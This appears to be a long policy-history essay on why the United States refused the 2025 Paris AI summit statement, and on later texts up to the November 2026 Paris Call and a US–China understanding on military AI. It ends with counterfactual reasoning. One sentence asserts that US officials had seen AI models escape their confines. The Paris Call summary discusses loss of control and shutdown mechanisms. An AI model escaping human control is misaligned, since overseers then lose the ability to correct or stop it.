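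Vance didn't need the French mood to find his message either. On the opening day, the Associated Press already expected him to push back against European oversight of AI, in a report carried by Newsday (2025). It described his trip, which continued to a security conference in Munich, as part of Trump's "aggressive new approach to diplomacy". Fei-Fei Li recalled for Stanford HAI that the American embassy held its own event, where Lynne Parker of the White House science office talked about America's opportunity in AI.

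Another reason to doubt that Vance wanted to look ordinary is that he criticised his hosts' laws in front of them and warned the room about China with the Chinese vice premier sitting a few yards away. He seems to have wanted people to notice how his position differed from theirs. The difference would have been greater at a safety summit, which might have appealed to a politician trying to display a new American policy.

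The French summit's tone may still have influenced officials in other capitals in ways that left no record. They may have concluded that caution was out of favor and that there was no point in defending it to Washington. But DFRLab observed that Europe's leaders came with competition as their priority, which suggests that many had reached this conclusion before they arrived.

### Allies who might have pressed Washington

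A united group of allies might have made it awkward for the United States to refuse to sign. The fourth claim is that France divided them with a statement that some thought too weak to defend. If so, there should be signs that allies tried to pressure the United States and failed because they disagreed about the statement.

Wildeford's list of non-signatories is the best evidence for a split. Besides the United States and Britain, he named Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines as countries that had signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Paris statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several countries from the Bletchley process had refused, though some governments may simply not have got round to signing. The French presidency said countries could still join in the hours after the summit.

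If Wildeford's list is complete, 22 of the 28 Bletchley countries signed in Paris, including Japan, Canada, Australia, Germany and South Korea. China also signed, which surprised some observers, according to DW. The United States refused to join this fairly united group, and Britain was the only important ally that also stayed out.

This claim therefore depends on the reason for Britain's refusal, which is disputed. Campos and Touzet thought it could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. If so, a stronger text would have brought Britain and its experienced safety institute back to the opposite side of the argument from the United States. But ethicists quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* attributed the refusal to Britain's strategic alignment with the United States and its existing preference for lighter regulation. In that case, Britain followed the Americans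 out and was never likely to press them to stay.

The order of events fits the Oxford reading slightly better, because the American objections became public before Britain refused to sign. City AM reported that on Monday Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said Britain was still "in negotiations" and engaging fully with the French, and called the United States an "unignorable force". Britain refused a day later. The prime minister's spokesperson said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position", which is hard to believe when Kyle had been answering questions about those reasons on Monday. Still, the order of events over two days cannot show what Britain would have done if the text had been better.

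The organisers wanted an American signature, but no account of the negotiations describes any ally pressing the United States to sign, for example by threatening consequences if it refused. After the summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the series to end so that governments could work through existing bodies and a planned UN scientific panel. The Trump administration liked those institutions even less than the summits, so these officials do not seem to have been trying to win it back.

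The allies also had more pressing problems with Washington. Mowshowitz mentions American tariffs on steel and aluminium and threats of more tariffs on Canada and Mexico. A government worried about its exports would hesitate to risk goodwill over a non-binding declaration about AI. A stronger text might have given the allies more to defend, but there is little reason to think they would have defended it forcefully.

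### The promise from Seoul

Ministers had said in Seoul that they hoped to develop proposals for risk thresholds before the French summit. France left this goal out of the Paris statement, so the United States did not have to disown it. Perrigo (2025), in *AI regulation takes backseat Paris summit*, reported that governments and companies had agreed in Seoul to define international red lines in Paris. Tegmark told him, "It almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley."

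Perrigo's description makes the promise sound firmer than it was, but even an ambition on the agenda would have required some American response. If the administration had feared having to respond, we would expect it to have asked for the thresholds to be dropped, or another government to have tried to raise them and met resistance. The draft of 30 January contained no thresholds, and nobody has reported an American request to remove them. France seems to have removed the need for an American response before the Americans showed any interest in avoiding one.

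Macron could have used the obligation to ask the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind to explain, in front of Vance, when each of their companies would stop developing a model. According to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, all four were in Paris. Most of the companies had published the safety frameworks they had promised. Wildeford praised new ones from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and pointed out that France's own Mistral had failed to publish its framework. But according to CSIS, none of the companies presented its framework at the event, and they used it to show new products instead.

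That hour would have been uncomfortable for an administration that associated safety with European regulators and "hand-wringing". The administration would have had to reject plans that American companies had written for themselves. The summit France actually held included no equally direct confrontation, so this part of the cover argument is somewhat persuasive.

The companies might not have helped much, though. Wildeford and Mowshowitz rejected Vance's suggestion that large technology companies secretly want regulation, because in their experience these companies lobby against it. If they are right, the companies' executives would gladly have presented voluntary plans but would not have urged Washington to accept common limits. Amodei wanted governments to enforce transparency, but he spoke for one company.

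Safety advocates also wanted to add more to the promise than the administration could easily have accepted. In recommendations for the summit, Bello (2024) of the Future of Life Institute proposed building the Seoul commitments into Europe's AI Act through its code of practice, setting clear international red lines, and increasing dialogue between the United States and China. Using the code was a sensible way to give voluntary promises some legal weight, but it would also have given European officials more influence over American companies, which Vance came to Paris to oppose. He could then have rejected the Seoul work as European overreach without addressing biological weapons.

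The obvious objection to the claim is that a hopeful sentence in a ministers' statement, signed by Biden's officials, would probably not have held Trump back. He had already revoked Biden's AI order and begun to leave the Paris climate agreement, even though it is a treaty.

### Whether the administration needed cover

The strongest objection to the cover argument is that the Trump administration did not act as if it wanted a discreet way out. It let its unhappiness with the summit's text become known beforehand, then refused to sign on the same day that its vice president publicly mocked the subject of the earlier summits. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the vice president's speech brilliant, according to Mowshowitz.

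Vance explained at length what he disliked about regulation but gave no reasons for refusing to sign the summit statement. A supporter of the cover argument could say that France made this silence easier by writing a document that nobody expected the Americans to justify rejecting. If they had refused a declaration on preventing AI-assisted terrorism, journalists would have kept asking why until they got an answer. That is probably true, and Vance's speech suggests the administration would have answered that America takes security seriously, will protect its technology from its enemies, and does not need an international agreement to do so.

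A more promising version of the argument concerns people inside the American government. Mowshowitz was "highly confident" that some members of the administration did not share Vance's view. A summit about testing and thresholds might have given them a reason to raise the subject with senior officials and insist that specialists attend. France's programme gave them no such reason, and because the summit was about investment, the United States could leave its testers out of the delegation without having to justify it.

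This would be a real loss even if Vance was never going to change his mind. Accounts from officials who argued for a different approach and lost should show signs of it, but no such account has appeared so far. The sources for Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) revealed the cancelled trip but did not say whether anyone had fought the decision or whether the French agenda had played any part in it.

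## What did the United States do at later meetings?

Since February 2025, the Trump administration has had to respond to several other texts on AI, written by different hosts about different subjects. Its responses are a rough test of the two arguments. If France's framing mattered in 2025, the administration should have been more willing to join when a meeting dealt with severe risks, or at least uncomfortable about staying out. If it had already settled its policy, it should have decided based on the commitments in each text, whatever the subject.

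The second prediction has been more accurate. The United States endorsed a broad text about sharing the benefits of AI in New Delhi in February 2026. It later offered China a system of warnings about AI incidents, which few people would have predicted from Vance's speech. Nine months after New Delhi, it took part in a French meeting on severe risks but did not sign the declaration, the Paris Call.

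### Opposition at the United Nations

On 24 September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit, the UN Security Council debated AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the council that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI or to govern it globally. But the two bodies that the UN had agreed to create, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that the Paris signatories had supported, cannot make rules.

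The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to check compliance. He even said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. His proposal did not address risks from AI itself, so it was quite different from the work that ministers had discussed in Seoul. Still, he was willing to work with other countries on a severe risk if the United States led.

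The administration did not soften towards the UN bodies once they were set up. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the 40 members of the panel, one of the two bodies that the signatories of the Paris statement had promised to start. The United States was one of the two countries that voted against. That recorded vote lends some support to the reports, from unnamed sources, that a role for the UN had put the Americans off the Paris statement a year earlier.

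### The New Delhi declaration

India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit, and moved the series even further from Bletchley's focus on safety than France had. The United States and China both supported the closing declaration, which came out a day late, on 21 February, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Britain and France endorsed it too, PTI's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) reported. It first had 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Indian information site Vikaspedia later counted 91 in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

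Safety is one of the declaration's seven headings, which the drafters called "chakras". *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills development. The seventh heading is resilient and efficient AI. The endorsers called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust", but they made no concrete commitments, Daily Sabah noted. None of them promised to test a model, set a threshold or report an incident. They offered voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capacity across countries.

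CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) likewise describes the principles as voluntary. On governance, the endorsers supported both stronger international cooperation and respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia. The administration liked the word "sovereignty", and the White House put it in the title of its own summary of the summit. The declaration created no global governance, so American officials could endorse it and reject global governance in the same week without contradicting themselves.

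In February 2026, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which Fortune describes as built around "inclusive, human-centric AI development". The declaration's motto was a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all, and its endorsers wanted the benefits of AI shared equitably. Neither this language nor China's endorsement deterred the United States. American officials may have stopped looking for the word "inclusive" by then, or minded it less from India than from a European government whose laws they disliked. But since they accepted the word in New Delhi, it was probably not the main reason they refused to sign in Paris in February 2025.

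The case also partly supports the cover argument. A host that understood the administration could get it to sign a summit text, as India did with a declaration similar in spirit to the French one. France might have done the same by dropping the UN bodies and praising sovereignty. It is unclear what this would have achieved on AI risk, since the New Delhi declaration included no requests for action on that subject.

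The United States also wanted India, the summit's host, to join Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for the minerals, chips and energy that AI depends on. India joined during the summit. Washington had launched the declaration in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain, but not China. It closely resembled the alliance described in the administration's July 2025 plan. Pax Silica has almost nothing to do with the safety of AI models, but it shows that the administration was willing to sign declarations about AI with other governments, at least when it had written them. That rules out one simple explanation of the 2025 refusal, that the administration objected to all such declarations.

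### Evian and the September alarm

France held the G7 presidency in 2026. On 17 June, leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, met the heads of AI companies at Evian. In *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), the Élysée, the French president's office, later presented its November meeting as a continuation of the one at Evian. The signatories of the Paris Call also cited Evian as groundwork but did not credit it with any particular decision.

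The meeting's timing is more informative than its result. When the leaders met, Anthropic's two most advanced models were still off the market on orders from the US government. This was the strongest action any G7 government was then taking against a frontier model, and the United States had taken it alone.

Other governments became more worried over the summer. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems in the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". France had not signed it when Le Monde Informatique reported on it in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 23 September, the UN Security Council met again to discuss AI.

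Trump was unmoved, at least in public, and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). Gold thought the White House and its allies were "lonely" in insisting that American AI should accelerate without governments setting ground rules, and that even the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sounded more cautious. Her description of Trump's diplomatic position was fair, although she was writing an opinion column and he hosted the companies' safety accord at the White House four days after it appeared. The Americans had shared the mood of the Paris summit in February 2025 while rejecting its text, but by September 2026 they were out of step with the prevailing mood as well.

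### An offer to China

In the same fortnight, the administration was discussing AI dangers with China, the country it most wanted to beat. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had told Axios the United States was open to talking about "shared risks" with China. The following Sunday, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to the White House that week.

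Afterwards Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky's Associated Press report *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Bessent said that with AI, as with any other activity that crosses borders, more openness between the two leading powers would help.

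The offer was narrow. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept their export controls on advanced chips out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group called the mechanism an "initial outcome" that other countries might follow. That description was generous, because the United States had only proposed the mechanism and China had agreed only to keep talking.

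It is also unclear how far Bessent spoke for the president. Trump was still resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. On 25 September he announced that Bessent would stay at the Treasury and not become his chief AI adviser (The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026)). A week later Bessent himself criticised AI "alarmism", although he conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026)). Although he did not campaign for AI safety, by the autumn he had become the closest thing the administration had to a diplomat for AI risk, and it sent him to Macron's meeting.

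### What the Paris Call contains

Macron convened that meeting on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About fifty leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. Macron had welcomed investors to the Grand Palais in 2025, but he now spoke of "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

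The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is the closest a French government has come to producing the hypothetical safety-focused declaration of the 2025 dispute. Governments, researchers and companies made three main commitments.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories named the risks of misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), "including loss of control". They agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. They also endorsed the institute network, which the United States had helped to found, as a way to make results comparable between countries.

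Under the second commitment, on accountability, signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life. National authorities would set or recognise those standards and oversee them, with independent outside evaluators. Governments recognised a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

Developers made the most concrete promise in the text, committing to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, in which companies did not promise a way to switch a model off. Internal use matters because a company may run a powerful model on its own computers for months before anyone outside sees it. The promise does not cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded, because the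 developer cannot shut those down. Developers only acknowledged the risk that someone will strip out a model's safeguards, and said that open models had benefits worth preserving. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models, were among the signatories.

The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. Signatories saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in promptly reporting serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI, and signs that something worse may follow. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the signatories did not commit to a new international mechanism for these warnings and agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

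The declaration is tentative throughout. The repository "could" include protocols for red teaming and the results of stress tests. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc reports that it contains no shared risk limits. Two and a half years after ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals on thresholds, even a small group of willing governments did not adopt any. American reluctance cannot fully explain this unless the drafters weakened the text in the hope of an American signature, which nobody has reported.

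### Who signed

The list of signatories grew within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It adds that the statement "remains open to new endorsements". Stanciuc gave the same six on the evening of the 10th, but by then the Dutch government had published a list of nine, which also includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. That is the fullest list of governments known so far.

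The lists of companies also differ slightly. Canada names ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits only Sakana AI, which may be a clerical slip, since the company's leadership had been at the meeting. The Canadian page also lists four civil-society organisations, among them LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation. The Dutch version and the French presidency's own English version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

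Of the governments that the hosts named as participants, only the United States did not sign. The Élysée names the leaders of eight foreign governments who took part, plus Bessent, and the longer Dutch list includes all eight governments and France. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Macron nonetheless wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. The participants may have agreed more in discussion than the signatures suggest, but it is just as likely that he overstated the agreement, as hosts tend to do after summits.

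Britain and the United States both refused to sign in 2025, with Britain citing national security. This time the text was about security, and Britain signed without the United States. According to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the meeting that countries had to be "clear eyed" about the risks, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, and said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham was not prime minister in 2025, so the change may be partly due to him. But the simplest reading is that Britain's complaint had been at least partly genuine, and that a safety-focused summit in 2025 would have had a good chance of keeping Britain in.

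### Bessent took part and the United States did not sign

No American official has publicly explained why the United States did not sign, so the reasons have to be inferred from the text and the administration's other statements.

Most of the objections reported in 2025 do not apply to the Paris Call, and a text drafted to meet them could have looked much like it. The Call contains nothing about sustainability, gender equality or misinformation. It gives the UN no new role and mentions it only in connection with the Security Council's September meeting. China was not a party. National authorities, not an international body, would set or recognise the safety standards.

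A government that disliked regulation would still have found plenty to object to. The signatories began by agreeing on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". They accepted official oversight throughout a model's life, whereas the review Trump had ordered in June was voluntary. The passage on cross-border damage could matter greatly to the United States, whose companies make most of the leading models, because it points towards foreign claims against American firms. None of this would have bound the United States, but if it had signed, other governments and American litigants could have quoted the text.

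Timing might also explain why the United States had not signed. Britain and Japan were missing from the first list but appeared on a later one, so a government could take part on Monday and sign afterwards. The American process may have been slower. This explanation looked more plausible on 10 November than it does a month later, because no American signature has been reported since.

One possibility is that the administration liked some of the content but did not want a multilateral agreement. In September Bessent offered China an arrangement for reporting dangerous AI incidents. In November he discussed much the same idea with American allies, but his government did not sign the declaration that included the idea, even though the declaration committed signatories to very little on that point. Warnings between governments therefore cannot have been the problem. In a bilateral arrangement,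 however, Washington decides what to reveal, gets information from the only other country with comparable models, and does not have to accept anyone else's framework for evaluation.

The episode also tests a claim central to the cover argument, that American officials would have been embarrassed to reject a safety text their own companies accepted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but their government did not. It gave no reason and faced no visible consequences. Stanciuc's report, which was mainly about the companies and their critics, gave the American absence half a sentence. The test is weaker than it might have been because Google and Meta were also absent, so the administration was not opposing a united industry. The administration also sent a cabinet member, which avoided the appearance of walking out. It had made no such effort in 2025, so some officials may have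 been concerned about appearances this time.

### Shenzhen

At talks with Xi in Shenzhen ten days after the Paris Call, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted cooperation on safety and a technology that stays under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump's remarks are the best available guide to why his government had not signed in Paris, although he was not talking about the Paris Call.

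The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions involving AI. He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters).

The understanding had a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new one seems to cover more decisions, but "involve" is weaker than "control", because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still involved. It covers how armies use AI, but not the risk that a company's model might escape or help terrorists. Even so, within two days Trump had refused common rules for AI but accepted a common principle about one of its most dangerous uses.

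### The cases side by side

| Text | Date | Framing | Content on severe risks | Governance wording | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Inclusion, sustainability, access | A short paragraph that singled out misinformation | Support for a UN panel and dialogue | Signed | Refused | Refused |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Secure supply chains | Almost none | Partnership led by Washington | Outside | Launched it | Signed |
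| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Shared benefits of AI | General support for secure and trustworthy AI | Voluntary principles, respect for national sovereignty | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Safety and security of frontier AI | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, shutdown, incident warnings | Common evaluation framework, standards under national authorities | Did not sign | Took part, did not sign | Signed |
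| Shenzhen understanding | November 2026 | Military AI | Humans involved in military decisions | None beyond the two governments | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed | Not a party |

The framing of a text is a poor predictor of whether the United States supported it. The administration refused one text about inclusion but endorsed another, and it left a multilateral safety text unsigned but reached a bilateral understanding on a severe danger. China's participation is no better a predictor, since the United States joined China in New Delhi and Shenzhen but stayed out of the Paris Call, which China had not joined either.

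The governance column explains these decisions much better. The United States accepted texts that left it free to act as it liked and texts it had shaped. It stayed out when other governments proposed common institutions, frameworks or standards, even mild ones. The prior-shift argument predicts this pattern if the shift was against sharing authority rather than against taking AI risk seriously.

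This rule may fit only because it was chosen to match the cases. There are just five texts, and they differ in so many ways that other rules could fit too. For instance, the United States joined everything that was hosted in Asia or that it had organised itself, and signed neither of the texts that France had drafted. A dispute with Europe over technology law would produce the same pattern as a principled dislike of global governance. The US vote against the UN panel is some evidence for a dislike of global governance, because that vote had little to do with Europe.

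### Why the Paris Call is an imperfect substitute for 2025

November 2026 is an imperfect test of whether a safety-focused Paris summit could have kept the United States in AI risk cooperation. It had the same US president, the same host and the safety agenda that critics had wanted all along. But almost everything else had changed, and not all of the changes affected the chance of US cooperation in the same direction.

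By November 2026 AI had become more capable, and the administration had seen models escape their confines and had itself restricted a release. This should have made a safety text easier to sign than in February 2025. The United States still stayed out, which suggests that it would have been even less likely to sign one then.

The administration's position had also become firmer. In February 2025 some of its officials were apparently still trying to edit the French text, but by November 2026 it had a written strategy and a record of rejecting global governance. New governments sometimes sign texts before anyone has worked out the objections to them. The United States might therefore have signed a well-prepared safety text in 2025 that it would not have signed in 2026, though the revocation of Biden's order and the cancelled travel of the testing staff suggest that this would have needed luck.

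A safety-focused summit in 2025 would probably also have offered a different text, closer to those of Bletchley and Seoul, with general language on catastrophic risks, a review of company promises and perhaps some provisional thresholds. Apart from the thresholds, that text would have been less demanding than the Paris Call, with its strict compliance, official oversight and liability across borders. The United States might have accepted it while refusing the Paris Call. A meeting of ten governments, held largely by video, also puts less pressure on a government that stays away than a summit that dozens of leaders attend in person.

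The strongest objection from a supporter of the cover argument is that the later refusals may be consequences of the first. If the administration learned in February 2025 that it could walk away without consequences, its later conduct at the UN and over the Paris Call cannot show what it would have done otherwise. Other governments learned from the first refusal too, and may have written the Paris Call for whoever was willing to sign, with little hope that the United States would. This objection is hard to refute because all the later meetings took place after that lesson. It is weaker where the administration behaved the same way on subjects the summit didn't cover. Trump began withdrawing from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement three weeks before the summit.

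## Would a different summit have changed the result?

Blaming France for the American exit requires imagining a summit that never took place, and so does claiming that no summit could have helped. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) points out that nearly every causal claim depends on this kind of reasoning, which the historian E. H. Carr had dismissed as "parlour games". To say that x caused y implies that without x, y would probably have been different. But people may invent "counterfactuals of convenience", alternative pasts that confirm what they already believed.

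### Rules for imagining another past

In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, goes through one by one. A good counterfactual should:

- state clearly what changes and what result should follow;
- rest on assumptions that contradict neither one another nor the change itself;
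- alter as few established historical facts as possible;
- agree with well-supported theories;
- agree with well-supported statistical patterns;
- rely on principles that people can test against other real cases.

Small differences in the imagined change can greatly alter the result. Levy notes that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914, Austria's response might have depended on whether the assassin never fired or missed him and killed his wife. "Safety-focused summit" is at least as vague, since it could mean a summit that produces a page on biological weapons or one that sets limits for every AI company. A government might accept one and reject the other.

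The rule about changing few facts favours events that nearly went the other way, such as the American presidential election of 2000. For Levy, an option that leaders overlooked by accident can also qualify, but not one they rejected because its drawbacks seemed too great, since one would have to change their reasons too. France deliberately passed over a safety summit, so imagining one breaks the rule. Deleting a few phrases that the Americans reportedly disliked would be consistent with it.

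Virmajoki thinks the rule is useful but not universal. A factor helps explain an outcome if changing it would have changed the outcome, even if the change is far-fetched. Far-fetched changes are harder to assess because there are few real cases to compare them with. So imagining an unlikely French summit can still help show whether the agenda mattered, though not whether anyone could reasonably have expected France to choose a different agenda.

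People can also easily forget what else would have changed. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, considers the idea that Richard Nixon, had he won in 1960, would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba two years later. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, the Soviet Union would not have had a communist Cuba to put missiles in.

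Later events can also lead to the same outcome despite an earlier change. Levy quotes the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy on the attack at Pleiku that preceded American escalation in Vietnam: "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another always comes along. An administration that disliked international AI governance would have had other chances to leave AI risk cooperation after February 2025.

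The criteria about theory are the hardest to meet because Lebow doubts that international relations has any generally accepted theories. The best available substitute is the administration's later pattern of avoiding common frameworks, which can at least be tested against the next American decision.

### When several causes are each enough

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of several assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Removing any single shot would not have saved the victim, so someone who considers the shots one at a time will wrongly conclude that none mattered. In a related case, pre-emption, a second assassin holds fire only because the first has already pulled the trigger. Only the first assassin caused the death,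 but stopping her would not have saved the victim.

The United States may have had more than one sufficient reason to refuse to sign the statement. Possible reasons were the wording on inclusion and climate, the support for UN bodies, and the prospect of signing alongside China. If any two of these were each sufficient on their own, France could have removed one and still lost the signature. Alternatively, officials may have rejected the statement because of its title and never needed to argue about the United Nations. In that case, a better title would only have started that argument.

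Nobody has shown that any of these reasons was enough on its own to make the United States refuse to sign in Paris. The American endorsement in New Delhi is evidence against two of them, the wording on inclusion and China's signature. The later American vote against the UN's scientific panel makes the UN's role a more likely reason.

A cause can also work by making an outcome more likely. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone turns up a dial that raises the chance of a bomb exploding, and it explodes. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. Supporters of the cover argument could say the same about France's agenda. But the philosopher David Lewis, who developed this account, required the chance to be *much* lower without the cause. If the French agenda raised the chance of a refusal from a hypothetical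 85 per cent to 95 per cent, it made the refusal easier but hardly caused it in his sense.

Two opposing biases can affect the answer to this question. People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was bound to happen, as Levy notes of the end of the Cold War. Transformer predicted the refusal before it happened, which offers some protection against this bias. The other bias comes from the question itself. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts about the Cuban missile crisis. The experts saw more room for chance when asked at what point all violent outcomes became impossible than when asked at what point a peaceful outcome became inevitable, though the two questions are logically equivalent. Asking whether a different summit could have kept the United States in AI risk cooperation probably makes that outcome seem more likely than it was.

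### The same statement without the inclusion and climate wording

This alternative changes the least of the five. France would have had to change the title and cut the passages on gender equality and sustainability, along with the observatory on AI's energy use. It could have begun in December 2024, since the member states authorised the European Commission on 2 December to negotiate the summit's statements (Council of the European Union, 2025). But France had only fifteen days to respond to requests from the Trump administration, from the inauguration to the Commission's final version of 4 February.

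Cutting the climate passages would have removed a substantive disagreement as well as some unwelcome wording. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the call for sustainable AI might conflict with the scale of energy investment that AI would need, which Vance had emphasised. But the text would still have included the UN panel and dialogue. It would also have kept a sentence, found in the copy distributed by CNW (2025), that Vance is unlikely to have wanted to endorse because it praised Bletchley and Seoul as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety".

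France could have deleted those passages too, which would have made an American signature quite plausible. But India and many poorer countries had come for the language on access and inclusion, and some of them might have objected or lost interest. The remaining text would have contained almost nothing about severe risks, and an American signature on it would have done nothing for technical work or shared limits.

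### A short text on security risks

France could have kept its whole programme and added a one-page text on AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the theft of advanced models. Britain would probably have helped write it. France would have needed a draft by about mid-December for the Commission to negotiate it on behalf of the European Union. A smaller group of governments could have started negotiating in January, once the new American officials were in office.

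This is the text the Trump administration would have been most likely to sign. It would have matched Vance's idea of AI as a weapon to keep from enemies and the list of dangers that Lutnick later gave the American testing centre. The drafters would probably have had to leave out systems that escape human control, as Lutnick did. Safety advocates would have been right to regret that, because loss of control was half of what ministers had described in Seoul.

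China's participation would have been awkward because Vance warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, and the United States might have refused to sign a statement that China signed. Britain had dealt with the same problem at Bletchley by inviting China to the main summit but not to the smaller meeting on safety testing. France could have done the same, but it would have had to explain the exclusion to a Chinese vice premier who was attending the summit.

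The later evidence is mixed. The United States stayed out of the more demanding Paris Call but launched Pax Silica, which it had written itself. France might therefore have had to let Washington draft much of the security text, which Macron would have disliked. A signature would not have created any limits, but it could have helped technical work a little by giving officials at home a document to cite when they asked for staff and travel money.

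### A Bletchley-style summit with risk thresholds

Critics usually have in mind something like a summit planned around safety from the start, the alternative that would have required the most from France. Macron would have had to keep "safety" in the title, choose an organiser who believed in the subject by March 2024, and start work on thresholds soon after the Seoul summit that May. A British government team that knew the field had prepared the Bletchley summit. Velasco and colleagues warned before the Paris summit that later hosts might have less expertise in advanced AI safety than the early ones.

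A France that wanted a safety-focused summit would also have worried less about falling behind in AI and been less suspicious of warnings from American companies, and it might have taken a different position on European AI law. Even if we ignore those differences and imagine changing only the programme, as Virmajoki would allow, the American administration would still have been the same.

The Trump administration, whose official aim was AI dominance, would almost certainly have refused common thresholds. It might have signed a separate, vaguer declaration on catastrophic risks, as Biden's officials had, but its reported objection to "existential risk" makes even that doubtful.

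A safety-focused summit might have helped technical work more than diplomacy. American testers would have had an obvious reason to attend, and the departments would have found their absence harder to explain. But the summit could also have hurt the US AI Safety Institute, which survived the spring of 2025. If Vance had attacked the institute's work at a summit on that subject, his officials might have found it harder to keep. Nobody can know whether this would have happened, but people who imagine a bolder French agenda tend to assume that a confrontation would have helped.

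### A summit before the inauguration

France would have had to hold the summit in November 2024, as first planned, and commit to that date by the spring of 2024, before the Seoul texts announced a later one. It could have kept every theme on its agenda.

Biden's officials would almost certainly have signed, since they did not object to the word "inclusive" or to the United Nations. With a safety agenda, they could also have discussed a threshold that was already part of American policy. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that the United States gave extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The European Union, Britain's safety institute and the drafters of a Chinese AI law also used training compute to identify models that needed closer attention. Compute was a crude measure of what a model can do, which is what governments care about, but it gave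 ministers a number to start from.

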